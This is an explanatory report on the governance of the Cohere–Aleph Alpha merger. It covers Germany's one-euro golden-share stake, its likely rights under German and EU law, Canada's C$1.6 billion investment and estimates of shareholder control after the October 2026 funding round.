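# Digital-sovereignty safeguards in the Cohere–Aleph Alpha merger

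## The merger and what the companies announced

Cohere, a Canadian artificial-intelligence company, and Aleph Alpha, a smaller German one, signed an agreement on 16 September 2026 to combine under the Cohere name. Both sell AI systems to governments and to heavily regulated industries such as finance, defence and health care. They promote these systems as a way to achieve digital sovereignty, which is the ability of a state or an organisation to decide for itself who runs the digital systems it depends on and how they are run.

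On the day of signing, the companies restated a commitment to invest in Canada and Germany and announced what Cohere (2026) called "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". In late November the German government confirmed that it would take a stake in the combined company for one symbolic euro, with special rights attached. Outsiders cannot easily judge how tightly these arrangements bind the company because the agreement is not public. Most of what they know about it comes from press releases, ministry spokespeople and newspapers with sources in the talks.

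### The companies and their backers

Aidan Gomez, Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019. It is one of the few companies that train their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other AI products are built on. Its main products are the Command family of language models and North, a workplace AI service (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Before the deal, Cohere had raised about US$1.6 billion (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*) and had reportedly reached US$240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025. A funding round in September 2025 valued it at US$7 billion.

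Aleph Alpha, which Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded in Heidelberg in the same year, was initially seen as Germany's answer to OpenAI. In mid-2024 it left the foundation-model business and turned to software that companies and public bodies use to build their own chatbots and applications, though it still trains smaller, specialised models. Andrulis had to step down as chief executive some months before the deal, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. According to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*, the company offers a buyer its standing with German public-sector clients and its knowledge of European regulation.

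Aleph Alpha's finances were weak but not desperate before the deal. Its *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the group's consolidated accounts in the German parliament's lobby register, puts 2025 revenue at €41.5 million, up a third from €31.0 million in 2024. The net loss grew from €2.1 million to €34.1 million. Wages and salaries more than doubled to €27.7 million, while other operating income fell from €9.5 million to €0.4 million. At the end of 2025, the group had €67.8 million in the bank, about €25 million less than a year earlier, and no bank debt. At that rate, the cash would have lasted another two to three years.

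Hemmadi, citing the data firm PitchBook, reports that Aleph Alpha had raised about US$520 million from investors, while Deutscher puts the total at about US$126 million. Aleph Alpha's accounts show a capital reserve of €142.8 million, which is closer to the lower figure. The higher figure may include money other than share capital, such as research grants or orders.

The Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, was already a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, the smaller of the two merging companies. It is also the lead investor in Cohere, with a commitment of €500 million in "structured financing" (a term that can cover loans and convertible instruments as well as share purchases). The group will also supply computing, since the combined company plans to run a sovereign offering on STACKIT, the cloud service run by the group's technology arm,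 Schwarz Digits. heise's *AI Collaboration* judged that the deal would probably not have happened without the Schwarz Group.

The merger plan followed Canadian government support for Cohere and an AI agreement between Canada and Germany. In March 2025 the Canadian government finalised an investment of up to C$240 million in a C$725 million Cohere project to build computing capacity in Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). That August it signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere covering Canada's AI industry and the government's own AI services (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). On 14 February 2026 the two countries' digital ministers, Evan Solomon and Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI at the Munich Security Conference and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance (Government of Canada, *Canada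 and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Both ministers attended when the companies presented their plan in Berlin that April.

### From plan to signature, and no closing yet

The German business daily Handelsblatt reported the talks. According to its account, relayed in heise's *A political marriage?*, the German federal government actively supported a merger and also intended to become a key customer. On 24 April 2026 the companies announced "their plan to join forces" in a joint release, Schwarz Digits' *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026). The plan needed approval from shareholders and "competent authorities".

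The deal then took longer than some participants had hoped. On 3 July, Unternehmen-Heute's *Bericht*, an agency item again relaying Handelsblatt, listed the points still open: how many employees Cohere would take on, who would lead the company, and what protective rights the German government would get. Cohere, Aleph Alpha and Schwarz Digits replied jointly that they remained determined to bring the companies together. By late August, the specialist service Tagesspiegel Background reported that the deal was nearly final, according to *Bericht* (2026).

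Gomez announced the signing on 16 September at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montréal. A funding round followed on 29 October. On 26 November the German digital ministry confirmed a report in Der Spiegel about the one-euro stake and said the government was considering a larger stake.

The deal has not closed, as far as the public record shows. In its September blog post, Cohere described it as "subject to final regulatory approvals" and made the new leadership appointments effective only at closing. Riehl (2026) reported in *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* that the deal should close later in the year. In early October, Aleph Alpha was still presenting Kolibri, a new language model for public administration and industry, under its own name (*Aleph Alpha*, Pforzheimer-Zeitung, 2026). Knauth's (2026) agency-based report of 26 November, *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, refers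 to an agreed combination and does not mention completion. The lack of a completion report is only indirect evidence, but companies with this much political backing would be unlikely to complete the deal without announcing it.

Neither the April release nor the condition in the September blog post names an authority, so it is unclear which approvals are outstanding. The type of deal suggests competition clearance and foreign-investment review, a government's legal power to examine, impose conditions on or block a foreign buyer's purchase of a domestic company. The September condition also doesn't mention shareholders, which suggests that Aleph Alpha's owners have agreed. The German finance ministry's approval in November covers the government's own one-euro stake, not the merger.

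### Why people call the merger a takeover

The companies speak of joining forces and of a "business combination", but most reporters have more bluntly described an acquisition. Tech.eu's article is titled *Aleph Alpha to be acquired by Cohere* (2026), Knauth calls the deal a takeover in fact if not in name, and a source familiar with the deal told Riehl's outlet, BetaKit, in April that Cohere was buying Aleph Alpha. Cohere's finance chief, Francois Chadwick, came close to the same description in a Reuters interview. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) quote him as saying that "we are bringing Aleph Alpha into Cohere", before adding that the two would merge.

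The usual evidence is the division of shares, about 90% for Cohere's shareholders and 10% for Aleph Alpha's. Nearly every account of the deal repeats these figures, which appear to come from one Handelsblatt report on 24 April. Mukherjee and Ersen credit the newspaper, as does Hemmadi, while Tech.eu credits "German media" and The Next Web gives no source. The April release does not give the split. The figures are plausible and widely accepted, but their repetition in other articles does not make them more reliable.

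osna.fm's *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants* passes on an explanation, that the split follows the ratio of the two companies' revenues. The published numbers fit this only loosely. Aleph Alpha's €41.5 million is somewhere near US$48 million. Set beside Cohere's US$240 million, that would be about 17% of the total, although recurring revenue and revenue in audited-style accounts are not quite the same measure.

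Aleph Alpha's owners did even worse when measured by past valuations. The Next Web values the company at about US$3 billion after its November 2023 round and Cohere at US$7 billion, which would have given Aleph Alpha's owners a 30% share. Press reports put the combined company at around US$20 billion. Their tenth of that is worth US$2 billion, a third less than the 2023 valuation, while the Cohere shareholders' US$18 billion is more than two and a half times Cohere's last valuation. These comparisons are rough, because the US$20 billion is a press figure that may include money investors had yet to put in, and the 2023 valuation dates from before Aleph Alpha gave up on large models. Still, the terms look like those of a purchase paid for in shares.

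In a footnote to the Business Wire copy of the April release, Cohere specified that the deal needed approval from Aleph Alpha's shareholders. This also suggests that the deal was not a merger of equals, in which one would expect both companies' shareholders to have to approve it.

A 10% holding does not ordinarily decide anything in a company, and heise concluded in April that the Canadians would clearly be in charge. Any lasting German influence therefore has to come from special rights, a contract, management posts or the law, rather than from Aleph Alpha's old shareholders. This probably explains why protective rights for the government were among the points still open in July.

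Germany's visible role in the merger grew between the two announcements. In April, the plan was for the combined company to have its headquarters in Canada, and Cohere said it would stay Canadian-owned. By September, the plan was for headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer, and Weinbach will become chief research officer.

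### The wording of September

In the subheading of its 16 September press release, Cohere "reaffirms" that it will invest in Canada and Germany, which it calls its home countries. It adds that it "provides" special governance safeguards "tied to digital sovereignty".

The wording is careful. The investment phrase includes no amount or period, and "reaffirms" implies that nothing new is being offered. The company "provides" the safeguards, but the phrase leaves open who could enforce them, and "tied to" is weaker than "protecting" or "guaranteeing". A customer or a parliament could not hold anyone to these words alone, although a subheading doesn't usually contain legal detail and a vague summary can accompany a strict contract.

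Cohere's shorter blog post of the same day omits both promises from its subheading, which instead describes the company as "deeply rooted in both countries with headquarters, R&D centers, and leadership roles". The passage under "Commitment to Canada and Germany" covers the two headquarters, the Heidelberg office and a headcount of more than 1,000 across both continents, but contains neither an investment pledge nor the word "safeguards". The headcount is the sum of the two workforces, and the post does not present it as a promise to keep jobs. Riehl's report from the day of the announcement also covers the offices, the headcount and the new positions, but not the safeguards.

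### What is public

The published documents are mostly announcements. The texts that would create enforceable rights are missing, as of early December 2026.

| Document | Published? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Joint release, 24 April 2026 | Yes | The plan, its conditions, the Schwarz financing, the role of STACKIT |
| Press release, 16 September 2026 | Yes | The signing, the investment commitment, the phrase "governance safeguards" |
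| Cohere's blog post, 16 September 2026 | Yes | Headquarters, headcount, new leadership, outstanding approvals |
| Aleph Alpha's consolidated accounts for 2025 | Yes | Revenue, losses and cash before the deal |
| Canadian government releases, 2025 and 2026 | Yes | Public investment in Cohere, the memorandum of understanding, the declaration with Germany |
| Business combination agreement | No | The terms of the merger, including any safeguards written into it |
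| Articles of association for the combined company | No | Voting rights, share classes, any veto |
| Terms of the German one-euro stake | No | Known only from press reports and a ministry spokesperson's summary |
| Schwarz Group's financing terms | No | Known only by amount and by the label "structured financing" |

No customer contract between the German government and the combined company is public. The Next Web wrote in April that the government was about to become an anchor customer (a large, reliable early buyer). In July, Unternehmen-Heute still described this as a prospect that might interest Cohere.

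### Three questions inside "digital sovereignty"

The companies use "sovereign" to mean several things at once. Splitting the term into three questions is useful because a provider can do well on one and badly on another.

The company is controlled by its owners, its directors and anyone with a veto, who can sell the business, move its research abroad or stop serving a customer. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told The Logic that governments want as much of the technology as possible in domestic hands, while companies want to be sure they will keep access to critical systems. Both depend on who controls the company. But "domestic" means different things in Ottawa and Berlin. Wildberger joked at the April announcement that the company had German-Canadian citizenship, and heise noted that there were not yet any standard rules for taking European sovereignty wishes into account.

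European law may set a stricter test for sovereignty than the minister does. According to *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026), Europe's cloud act (not the American law of similar name) uses an untested definition of sovereignty based on EU ownership and control. If the reported share split is right, the combined company would have trouble meeting that definition if it is read literally. The Next Web raises the same doubt about a company "with 90% Canadian ownership", but that phrase goes too far because the 90% would belong to Cohere's shareholders, who may not all be Canadian.

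Who can reach the data depends less on the owner's nationality than on where the software runs and who operates the machines. The weakest safeguard is data residency, a promise to store and sometimes process data in a named country or region. The strongest is air-gapped deployment, in which the software runs on the customer's own machines with no connection to outside networks. A foreign supplier whose product runs air-gapped has less access to a ministry's files than a domestic supplier that hosts them. The plan to use STACKIT concerns access to data, as does Gomez's assurance in Schwarz Digits' release that customers can have "absolute certainty that their data remains their own".

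Governments can order companies within their jurisdiction to hand over data or to stop a service. The best-known example is the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. An American provider can therefore be ordered to produce German data that it keeps in Frankfurt. In the April release, Scheer spoke of customers who refuse to hand control of their AI to "a single provider or jurisdiction". The Next Web counts freedom from the CLOUD Act among the combined company's advantages, but a company with headquarters in Toronto and Berlin could still come under US jurisdiction through its business in the United States.

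Judging by their name, the governance safeguards concern who controls the company. Even a strong German government veto over the company's sale would not stop a court in another country from ordering it to produce a customer's data.

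## Germany's one-euro stake and its special rights

Outsiders do not know whether the German government will have such a veto, because the ministries have not published the rights that come with the one-euro stake.

### What Berlin has confirmed

According to the agency report *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*, citing Der Spiegel, the stake that the finance ministry approved gives the federal government "weitgehende Sonderrechte" (extensive special rights). The word "extensive" comes from the journalists rather than a quoted official. The digital ministry's spokesperson said the government would receive "concrete governance guarantees that secure the goal of digital sovereignty", and that the company was committing itself to jobs, research and investment in Germany.

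The ministry named no amount for the larger stake under review and described it only as a "further-reaching" option. The teaser of *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) calls the stake "considerably larger". That may well be accurate, since the comparison is with one euro, but the ministry's wording does not commit it to a considerable increase.

*Bund prüft größere Beteiligung an KI-Anbieter Cohere* (2026) also credits Der Spiegel, so the press reports do not independently confirm one another. Because the merger has not closed, the company has probably not issued the share yet.

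The spokesperson's statement leaves the important terms open:

- whether the government can veto any decision, and which ones
- whether it gets a seat on the board, or an observer who attends without voting
- what information the company owes it
- whether the rights cover a sale of the company or a move abroad
- when the rights expire, and whether the government can pass them on
- which company issues the share, and which public body holds it

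"Extensive" does not narrow this down much. An observer and a quarterly report would already be extensive rights for one euro.

### Are these the safeguards from September?

They probably are, at least in part. The ministry's phrase "governance guarantees" could almost be a translation of the one Cohere used in September. The timing also fits, since the government's protective rights were still unsettled two months before the signing.

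No public document connects the September safeguards to Germany's stake. The September announcement did not say who would benefit from the safeguards, and Canada could be a beneficiary too. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reported that the Canadian government invested up to C$1.6 billion, and *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere* (Potter, 2026) reported that the investment came with a promise to stay Canadian. The safeguards could therefore be a wider package that includes the German stake. It is also possible that the company announced a principle in September and negotiated the actual rights afterwards.

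### How a golden share works

A one-euro stake with special rights fits the usual meaning of "golden share", which is a share that gives its holder, normally a state, powers far out of proportion to its size. The quoted statement does not use the term.

Ordinary shareholders have to pay for influence. Under Canada's federal corporations act, a merger or a change to the company's articles (its constitution) generally needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so a shareholder needs more than a third of them to be sure of blocking it. Trinh gives Cohere's valuation as $36 billion, presumably in Canadian dollars. With one vote per share, a blocking stake would cost about C$12 billion. A golden share can provide the same power for a euro, in four steps:

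1. The existing shareholders vote to change the articles and create a special share, which the company issues to the state. In Canada this takes a two-thirds majority. In a GmbH, the usual form of private limited company in Germany, it takes three-quarters, and a notary has to record the vote.
2. The articles list the decisions that need the holder's consent. Typical entries are a sale of the company, a move of its headquarters, the closure of a site and any change to the list itself. The last entry stops the other shareholders from voting the rights away.
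3. When one of these decisions comes up, the company asks the holder for consent. Good drafting sets a deadline and states whether silence counts as a yes.
4. If the company goes ahead without consent, the holder can sue. A Canadian court can order a company to obey its articles and can, in some cases, set a transaction aside. German courts can likewise strike down shareholder resolutions that breach a GmbH's articles.

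The last step is less reliable than it sounds. Courts can reverse internal acts, such as a share issue, fairly easily. Contracts with outsiders are harder to reverse, because Canadian and German law both protect people who deal with a company without knowing that its managers have broken internal rules. A bidder for the whole company would have read the articles and could hardly claim ignorance, but a customer who bought a licence might not have read them.

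In many takeovers, the buyer acquires shares directly from their owners, and the company itself makes no decision. A rule that "the company may not sell its business without consent" would not apply to such a purchase, so the articles would also have to restrict share transfers or cover a change of control.

Germany may instead have put its rights in a contract with the company. The spokesperson's remark that the company "commits itself" to jobs and research sounds more like a contract term than a right attached to a share, though Germany could have both. A contract is easier to keep secret and to end on a fixed date, but it can be harder to enforce. If the company broke a promise to keep research in Heidelberg, the government would struggle to put a figure on its loss, and a court might not order the company to keep a laboratory open.

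### Which company issues the share

According to press reports, Germany is buying into Cohere. That most naturally means the Canadian parent, Cohere Inc. in Toronto, but short agency items often do not distinguish between companies in the same group. The stake could instead be in Aleph Alpha, which Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists as a GmbH in Heidelberg.

The one-euro price is weak evidence that the stake is in the German company. German law requires every GmbH share to have a nominal value in whole euros, so one euro is the smallest share a GmbH can issue. Shares under Canada's federal corporations act have no nominal value. But governments like symbolic prices, and one euro would be Berlin's natural choice for a stake in either company.

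The choice matters more than the price, because a right in one company does not automatically reach the other.

| | Share in the Canadian parent | Share in the German subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of the whole group | Within direct reach | Out of reach unless the articles also cover a change in the parent's ownership |
| Sale of Aleph Alpha alone | Within reach if the list includes subsidiaries | Within direct reach |
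| Cohere's own models and research in Toronto | Within reach | Out of reach |
| Closure of the Heidelberg site | Within reach if the list includes subsidiaries | Within direct reach |
| Information the law gives any shareholder | Annual accounts and certain corporate records | Broad access to the company's books and affairs |
| What the public can look up | The articles, but not private shareholder agreements | The articles and the list of shareholders |
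| Law governing the share | Canadian | German |

The share belongs in the parent company if Germany wants to keep an AI supplier out of foreign hands, but the subsidiary is a better place for it if Germany only wants to keep Aleph Alpha's staff and software in the country. Germany could also ask for a share in each.

Even without special rights, a one-euro share in the subsidiary would let Germany demand information from Aleph Alpha's managing directors and inspect its books. Every shareholder in a GmbH has this right, however small the stake, and the articles of association cannot remove it. The company may refuse a request if it has reason to fear that the shareholder will use the information to harm it.

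### A golden share with public terms

The US government's golden share in US Steel provides an example of a full set of terms. Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025 for about US$14.9 billion. President Donald Trump allowed the purchase after the companies signed a national-security agreement, and US Steel issued a single "Class G" share to the government. US Steel's public certificate of incorporation, the equivalent of articles of association, sets out the share's rights.

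US Steel needs the consent of the president, or of someone the president appoints, before it can:

- reduce or delay the investments that Nippon Steel promised, about US$11 billion by the end of 2028
- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal seat out of the United States
- change its name
- move production or jobs abroad
- close certain plants before agreed dates

The government can also appoint one director. The share pays no dividend. After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments take over the consent rights.

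The first reported test of the share came within three months, in September 2025, when US Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that the government would use its rights, and US Steel dropped the plan without a formal veto. The threat worked because the written list of rights attached to the share covered plant closures.

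The US government's share is in US Steel, the domestic subsidiary. It protects plants in Pennsylvania and Illinois but gives the government no say over Nippon Steel, the parent company in Tokyo. The German equivalent would be a share in Aleph Alpha.

The US Steel precedent is also less encouraging because an AI laboratory can decline less visibly than a steel mill, which is hard to move and whose closure is obvious. The company can stop replacing researchers who leave and train its next large model in Toronto without any single decision that would trigger a consent right. A German list of consent rights modelled on US Steel's would need something measurable, such as a minimum research budget, to be of much use in Heidelberg.

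### When German law lets the state hold shares

Section 65 of the Federal Budget Code (*Bundeshaushaltsordnung*) governs federal shareholdings in private-law companies. The federal government should take a stake only if four conditions are met:

1. It has an important interest in doing so and cannot achieve its purpose better and more economically in another way.
2. Its obligation to pay in money is limited to a fixed amount.
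3. It gains appropriate influence, especially on the supervisory board or a corresponding body.
4. The company prepares its annual accounts, and has them audited, to the standard that German law sets for large companies, unless other legal rules stand in the way.

The responsible ministry also needs the finance ministry's consent before it buys shares or increases a holding. This requirement very likely explains the approval that Der Spiegel reported, so the approval is weak evidence of how strong the special rights are.

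The one-euro stake easily meets the second condition, as long as it carries no further payment duty. To meet the first, the government can argue that public authorities will depend on the company's software. During the spring talks, heise had already described the merger as being in Germany's strategic interest. The government must also show that a contract would not have worked just as well, which is harder. Unlike a supply contract, which ends, a share can carry rights that last as long as the company does.

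The third condition is the best clue to the unpublished terms. One euro's worth of ordinary shares would bring no influence, so the special rights must provide the influence it requires. Since the law specifically mentions the supervisory board, a board seat or at least an observer seems more likely than not. This is not a strong inference, because the section is worded as a "should" rule, which allows exceptions, and the finance ministry might accept a veto as sufficient influence.

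A board seat in the Canadian parent would also be awkward. Canadian companies have one board of directors and no separate supervisory board, and every director must act in the best interests of the company, whoever nominated them. Under the Budget Code, the state's nominees should take account of federal interests. The two usually coincide, but they would conflict if a foreign bidder offered a very good price. An observer would avoid this conflict because observers have no vote.

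A larger stake would face a political hurdle that the one-euro stake does not, because it would require substantial public money. At Trinh's valuation, each percent of Cohere would cost about C$360 million. When the government wanted to buy into the tank maker KNDS in June 2026, the decision was due to go to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, according to *Bundestag entscheidet Mittwoch über Staatseinstieg bei KNDS* (2026). A substantial purchase of Cohere shares would probably take the same route, and members of parliament could then ask what Germany had gained from its one-euro stake.

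### The limits in EU law

The EU Court of Justice has struck down many golden shares. It starts from the free movement of capital, now in Article 63 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Special state powers can deter investors by reducing the influence that shares give them. The Court treats this as a restriction, which the state has to justify.

In the Volkswagen case of 2007, the Court examined a German law that applied only to Volkswagen. The law capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and required a majority of more than 80% for important decisions. Lower Saxony, the German state where Volkswagen is based, held about 20% of the shares and could therefore block those decisions, and the cap prevented any larger shareholder from outvoting it. The law also let the federal government and Lower Saxony each appoint two members of the supervisory board. Germany argued that the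 law protected workers and small shareholders, but the Court found that Germany had not shown why this required a privileged position for public authorities. Germany then removed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule, and in 2013 the Court accepted that these changes complied with the judgment.

The Portugal Telecom case is closer to a one-euro stake, because Portugal held only 500 special shares, a trivial part of the capital, with a veto over major decisions. In June 2010 the Spanish company Telefónica offered €7.15 billion for Portugal Telecom's interest in the Brazilian mobile operator Vivo. About 74% of the votes at the shareholders' meeting favoured the sale, but the government vetoed it. Eight days later the Court ruled that the special shares broke EU law. Portugal had argued that it needed them to keep telecommunications running in a crisis, but the Court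 said that this justification requires a genuine and serious threat, and that Portugal had set no precise criteria for using its veto. By the end of July, Telefónica had bought the stake for €7.5 billion.

In 2002, however, the Court upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. Belgium could oppose only specific decisions about strategic assets such as pipelines, and it had to act within short deadlines and give reasons that a court could review.

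By this standard, a German right to stop the transfer of software that the armed forces depend on would have a fair chance of being upheld, but a general veto over the combined company's strategy would not. Jobs and competitiveness, which feature most prominently in the spokesperson's statement, would be the weakest justification, because the Court does not accept purely economic aims as grounds for restricting the movement of capital.

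It is doubtful whether these limits apply to a Canadian company. They plausibly apply if Aleph Alpha issues the share, because it is a German company and Article 63 also protects investors from outside the EU. Germany could reply that the share deters nobody, since Aleph Alpha will have one owner, which agreed to the arrangement. That argument becomes weaker once the owner wants to sell, because the share could deter buyers.

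The case is weaker if the Canadian parent issues the share. Article 63 covers capital moving between EU countries and the rest of the world, so a French fund that wanted to buy Cohere shares could argue that Germany's veto made them less attractive. But most of the golden shares the Court has condemned were in formerly state-owned companies, and the state had written its privileges into law or the companies' articles when it privatised them. Here Germany is a new investor negotiating with a private company whose owners could have refused. If the state bargains like any other investor, there may be no state measure for the Court to review. However, no ordinary investor gets extensive rights for one euro, and Germany could also offer other benefits, such as government orders.

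The Court does not appear to have decided a case like this. Even if it ruled against the stake, the judgment would bind Germany, not Cohere. Germany would have to give up or narrow its rights, but Canadian law would still govern Cohere's articles.

### A hypothetical American bid

In a hypothetical case, a US software company offers US$40 billion in cash for the combined company in 2029, and the board wants to accept. In this scenario, Germany's share is in the Canadian parent and its terms cover a change of control.

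A veto over a sale makes Germany a party to the negotiations, because a bidder will make its offer conditional on German consent. The government can refuse, in which case the bid fails and shareholders lose the premium. More likely, it will set terms, such as keeping the Berlin headquarters for ten years and having a German operator run the systems used by ministries. If the companies try to complete the sale without consent, the government can ask a Canadian court to stop them. Germany has the most leverage before the sale. Once it has agreed, it depends on the promises it obtained in return and any rights the share still carries under the new owner.

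Under a consultation right, the company has to inform the government of a planned sale and hear its objections, perhaps for 30 days, but can then sell anyway. If it skips this step, a court might delay the sale until the consultation has taken place, but would have no reason to forbid it. Germany's influence during those 30 days would come mainly from being a customer. A ministry that threatens to cancel its contracts can lower the sale price or deter the bidder, provided that the ministry can switch to another supplier.

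An information right lets the government learn of the offer but gives it no power to act on it as a shareholder. If the right is drafted to require notice when the offer arrives, the government has weeks to look for a European counter-bidder or prepare a foreign-investment review. But if notice is due only after signing, the ministry may learn little that newspapers have not already reported.

If Germany's share were in the German subsidiary rather than the Toronto parent, an American company could buy the parent without changing Aleph Alpha's direct owner. The sale would not trigger Germany's veto unless the articles of association covered indirect changes of ownership.

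The bidder could also hire the staff and license the models without buying the company. In 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and reportedly paid the company about US$650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection remained nominally independent. Germany's veto could stop a similar deal only if it covered licences and transfers of the core models as well as the sale of shares, and even then it could not stop the researchers from resigning.

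## Shareholders, directors and foreign-investment law

Germany is one of several parties that could influence a sale of the combined company. A buyer would also have to persuade the other shareholders, and the German and Canadian governments both have the legal power to review a foreign purchase, whether or not they own shares.

### The October funding round

On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced the first close of its Series E funding round, in which it wants to raise up to C$7 billion (about US$5 billion) at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Frontier fatalism’*, the Schwarz Group's companies lead the round. Bell Ventures, Bullhound Capital and the Canadian government are new investors, while Inovia Capital, Nvidia and Prosperity7 Ventures had invested before. The target has grown since mid-September, when Riehl cited a Globe and Mail report of US$2 billion to US$3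 billion.

At a first close, some investors sign while the round stays open to others. Cohere declined to say how much these investors had committed, although Chadwick told Bloomberg that the first close included "most of it". A report by the news agency dpa on BÖRSE ONLINE prematurely describes the round as completed.

The new investors' share of the company depends on whether the C$35.7 billion includes their money:

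- If it does, a full round gives them 7 ÷ 35.7, or 19.6%.
- If it does not, the company is worth C$42.7 billion after the round, and they get 7 ÷ 42.7, or 16.4%.

Cohere's own valuation figure almost certainly includes the new money. Dina relays Bloomberg's figures of US$20.5 billion before the round and up to US$5 billion raised in it, for a total of up to US$25.5 billion. At the exchange rate Bloomberg uses to convert Canada's C$1.6 billion into US$1.14 billion, US$25.5 billion is C$35.8 billion, very close to Cohere's figure. A Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *Cohere估值达205亿美元* (2026), reports that Chadwick himself said the US$20.5 billion excludes the new money.

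The 19.6% is a ceiling. If investors put in only C$5 billion at the same starting valuation, they would own 14.8%.

### Who owns what after the round

The company has not published a list of shareholders and their stakes, but the reported figures allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the round is fully subscribed, that the US$20.5 billion valuation already includes Aleph Alpha, and that the reported 90–10 split is right. The second assumption is plausible because the Financial Times put the combined value of the two companies at around US$20 billion in April.

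| Holder | Estimated share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere's earlier shareholders | 72% | 90% of the company before the round |
| Aleph Alpha's former shareholders | 8% | 10% of the company before the round |
| Investors in the October round | 19.6% | C$7 billion of C$35.7 billion |
| Canadian government (part of the October round) | up to 4.5% | C$1.6 billion |
| Schwarz Group (part of the October round and of Aleph Alpha's 8%) | 4% | US$600 million, plus about a fifth of Aleph Alpha |

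The Schwarz Group's figure is the least certain. It relies on holdings in Aleph Alpha that heise online's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha* took from the magazine WirtschaftsWoche: just under 14% for Schwarz in mid-January, plus about 6% that it had agreed to buy from Bosch. "Structured financing" may also convert into shares at a better price than other investors pay, and Schwarz may have added to its US$600 million. dpa's first headline said Schwarz was investing "billions", but the agency withdrew the word because nobody had disclosed the individual contributions.

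Even so, neither Schwarz nor Canada comes close to a blocking minority. If each share carries one vote, the new investors and everyone from Aleph Alpha would together hold about 28%. That is less than the third needed to block a merger, so Cohere's earlier shareholders could pass a two-thirds resolution without them. But Nvidia and Inovia each belong to two of these groups, and few shareholders would vote as a bloc.

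Each company's shareholders are also of mixed nationality. Trinh, citing the data firm CB Insights, counts more than 60 investors in Cohere, including corporations, venture-capital firms and pension funds. Nvidia is American, as are Oracle, Salesforce, AMD and Cisco, which took part in earlier rounds directly or through their venture arms. Prosperity7 belongs to the Saudi state oil company Aramco. The American technology company HPE invested in Aleph Alpha, so the "German" 8% is partly foreign too. The size of the combined American holding is unclear. A large American minority holding would matter in a vote on a sale but would not by itself make the company American-controlled.

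### What Canada gets for its money

Canada's investment is much larger than Germany's one euro. It is probably the federal government's largest ever equity investment in a single private technology company, according to *Why Canada’s Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026), from the technology news site BetaKit. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026) calls it a "commercial investment". The government will pay in stages, and Cohere will report regularly on its commitments, which include staying incorporated and headquartered in Canada.

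The announcement's commitments include no board seat, veto or right to approve a sale. Canada may have some of these rights anyway, but Canada Development Investment Corporation, the state-owned company that negotiated the deal, declined to disclose the terms, as McIntyre (2026) reported in *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*. Leslyn Lewis, the opposition Conservatives' critic for AI, has asked what say Canadians will have in the company's direction and what would happen if its owners sold it. Venture investors who spoke to BetaKit raised similar questions about milestones and control.

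Staged payment gives Canada some leverage without special rights. If the company misses its targets, the government can withhold the next payment, provided the contract allows it. Canada does not have to prove a loss in court, whereas Germany might have to if it relied on a bare promise. But the leverage shrinks with every payment, and after the last one Canada would need a veto, a penalty or a right to sell its shares back to enforce anything.

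Canada probably has at least the same shareholder protections as other Series E investors. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which are paid out before ordinary shares if the company is sold and carry a separate vote on some decisions, such as issuing shares that rank above them. Holders of the series normally decide that vote by majority. Canada's C$1.6 billion would be about 23% of a full round, so Canada could not decide the vote alone.

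An American company could also buy every share in Cohere without breaking the promise to stay Canadian, as long as it left Cohere incorporated in Canada and kept a nominal headquarters in Toronto. Only a commitment about ownership would rule this out, and the announcement does not contain one.

The Canadian government sees its stakes in AI companies as a way to keep them in the country. Soltys (2026), in *Why Canada invested in Cohere*, describes the investment as part of a strategy to avoid losing more companies like the AI chip companies Taalas and Tenstorrent. Lucy Hargreaves of the policy group Build Canada objects that the federal government now owns and funds companies that it also regulates and buys from. These roles can conflict, because Canada gains as an owner from a high bid by an American buyer but may have to block that bid as a regulator.

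### Directors, voting classes and a stock-market listing

The board matters more than a few percent of the shares because it appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves budgets and decides whether to put an offer to shareholders. It is unclear who will sit on the board and whether Schwarz, Canada or Germany can nominate anyone. Schwarz is the most likely of the three to get a seat, since lead investors often do.

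Canadian law requires only a quarter of a federally incorporated company's directors to be resident Canadians. The parent company has no equivalent requirement for German directors, and nobody on its board has to represent Aleph Alpha. The federal corporate register lists directors, and companies must report changes within 15 days, so a new appointment would soon be public.

The division of votes may differ from the division of shares. Founders of technology companies sometimes keep shares with ten or more votes each, which lets them control the company while owning a small part of it. If Gomez and his co-founders have such shares, or receive them before a listing, the estimates above overstate other shareholders' influence. Cohere's articles would show whether the company has such shares.

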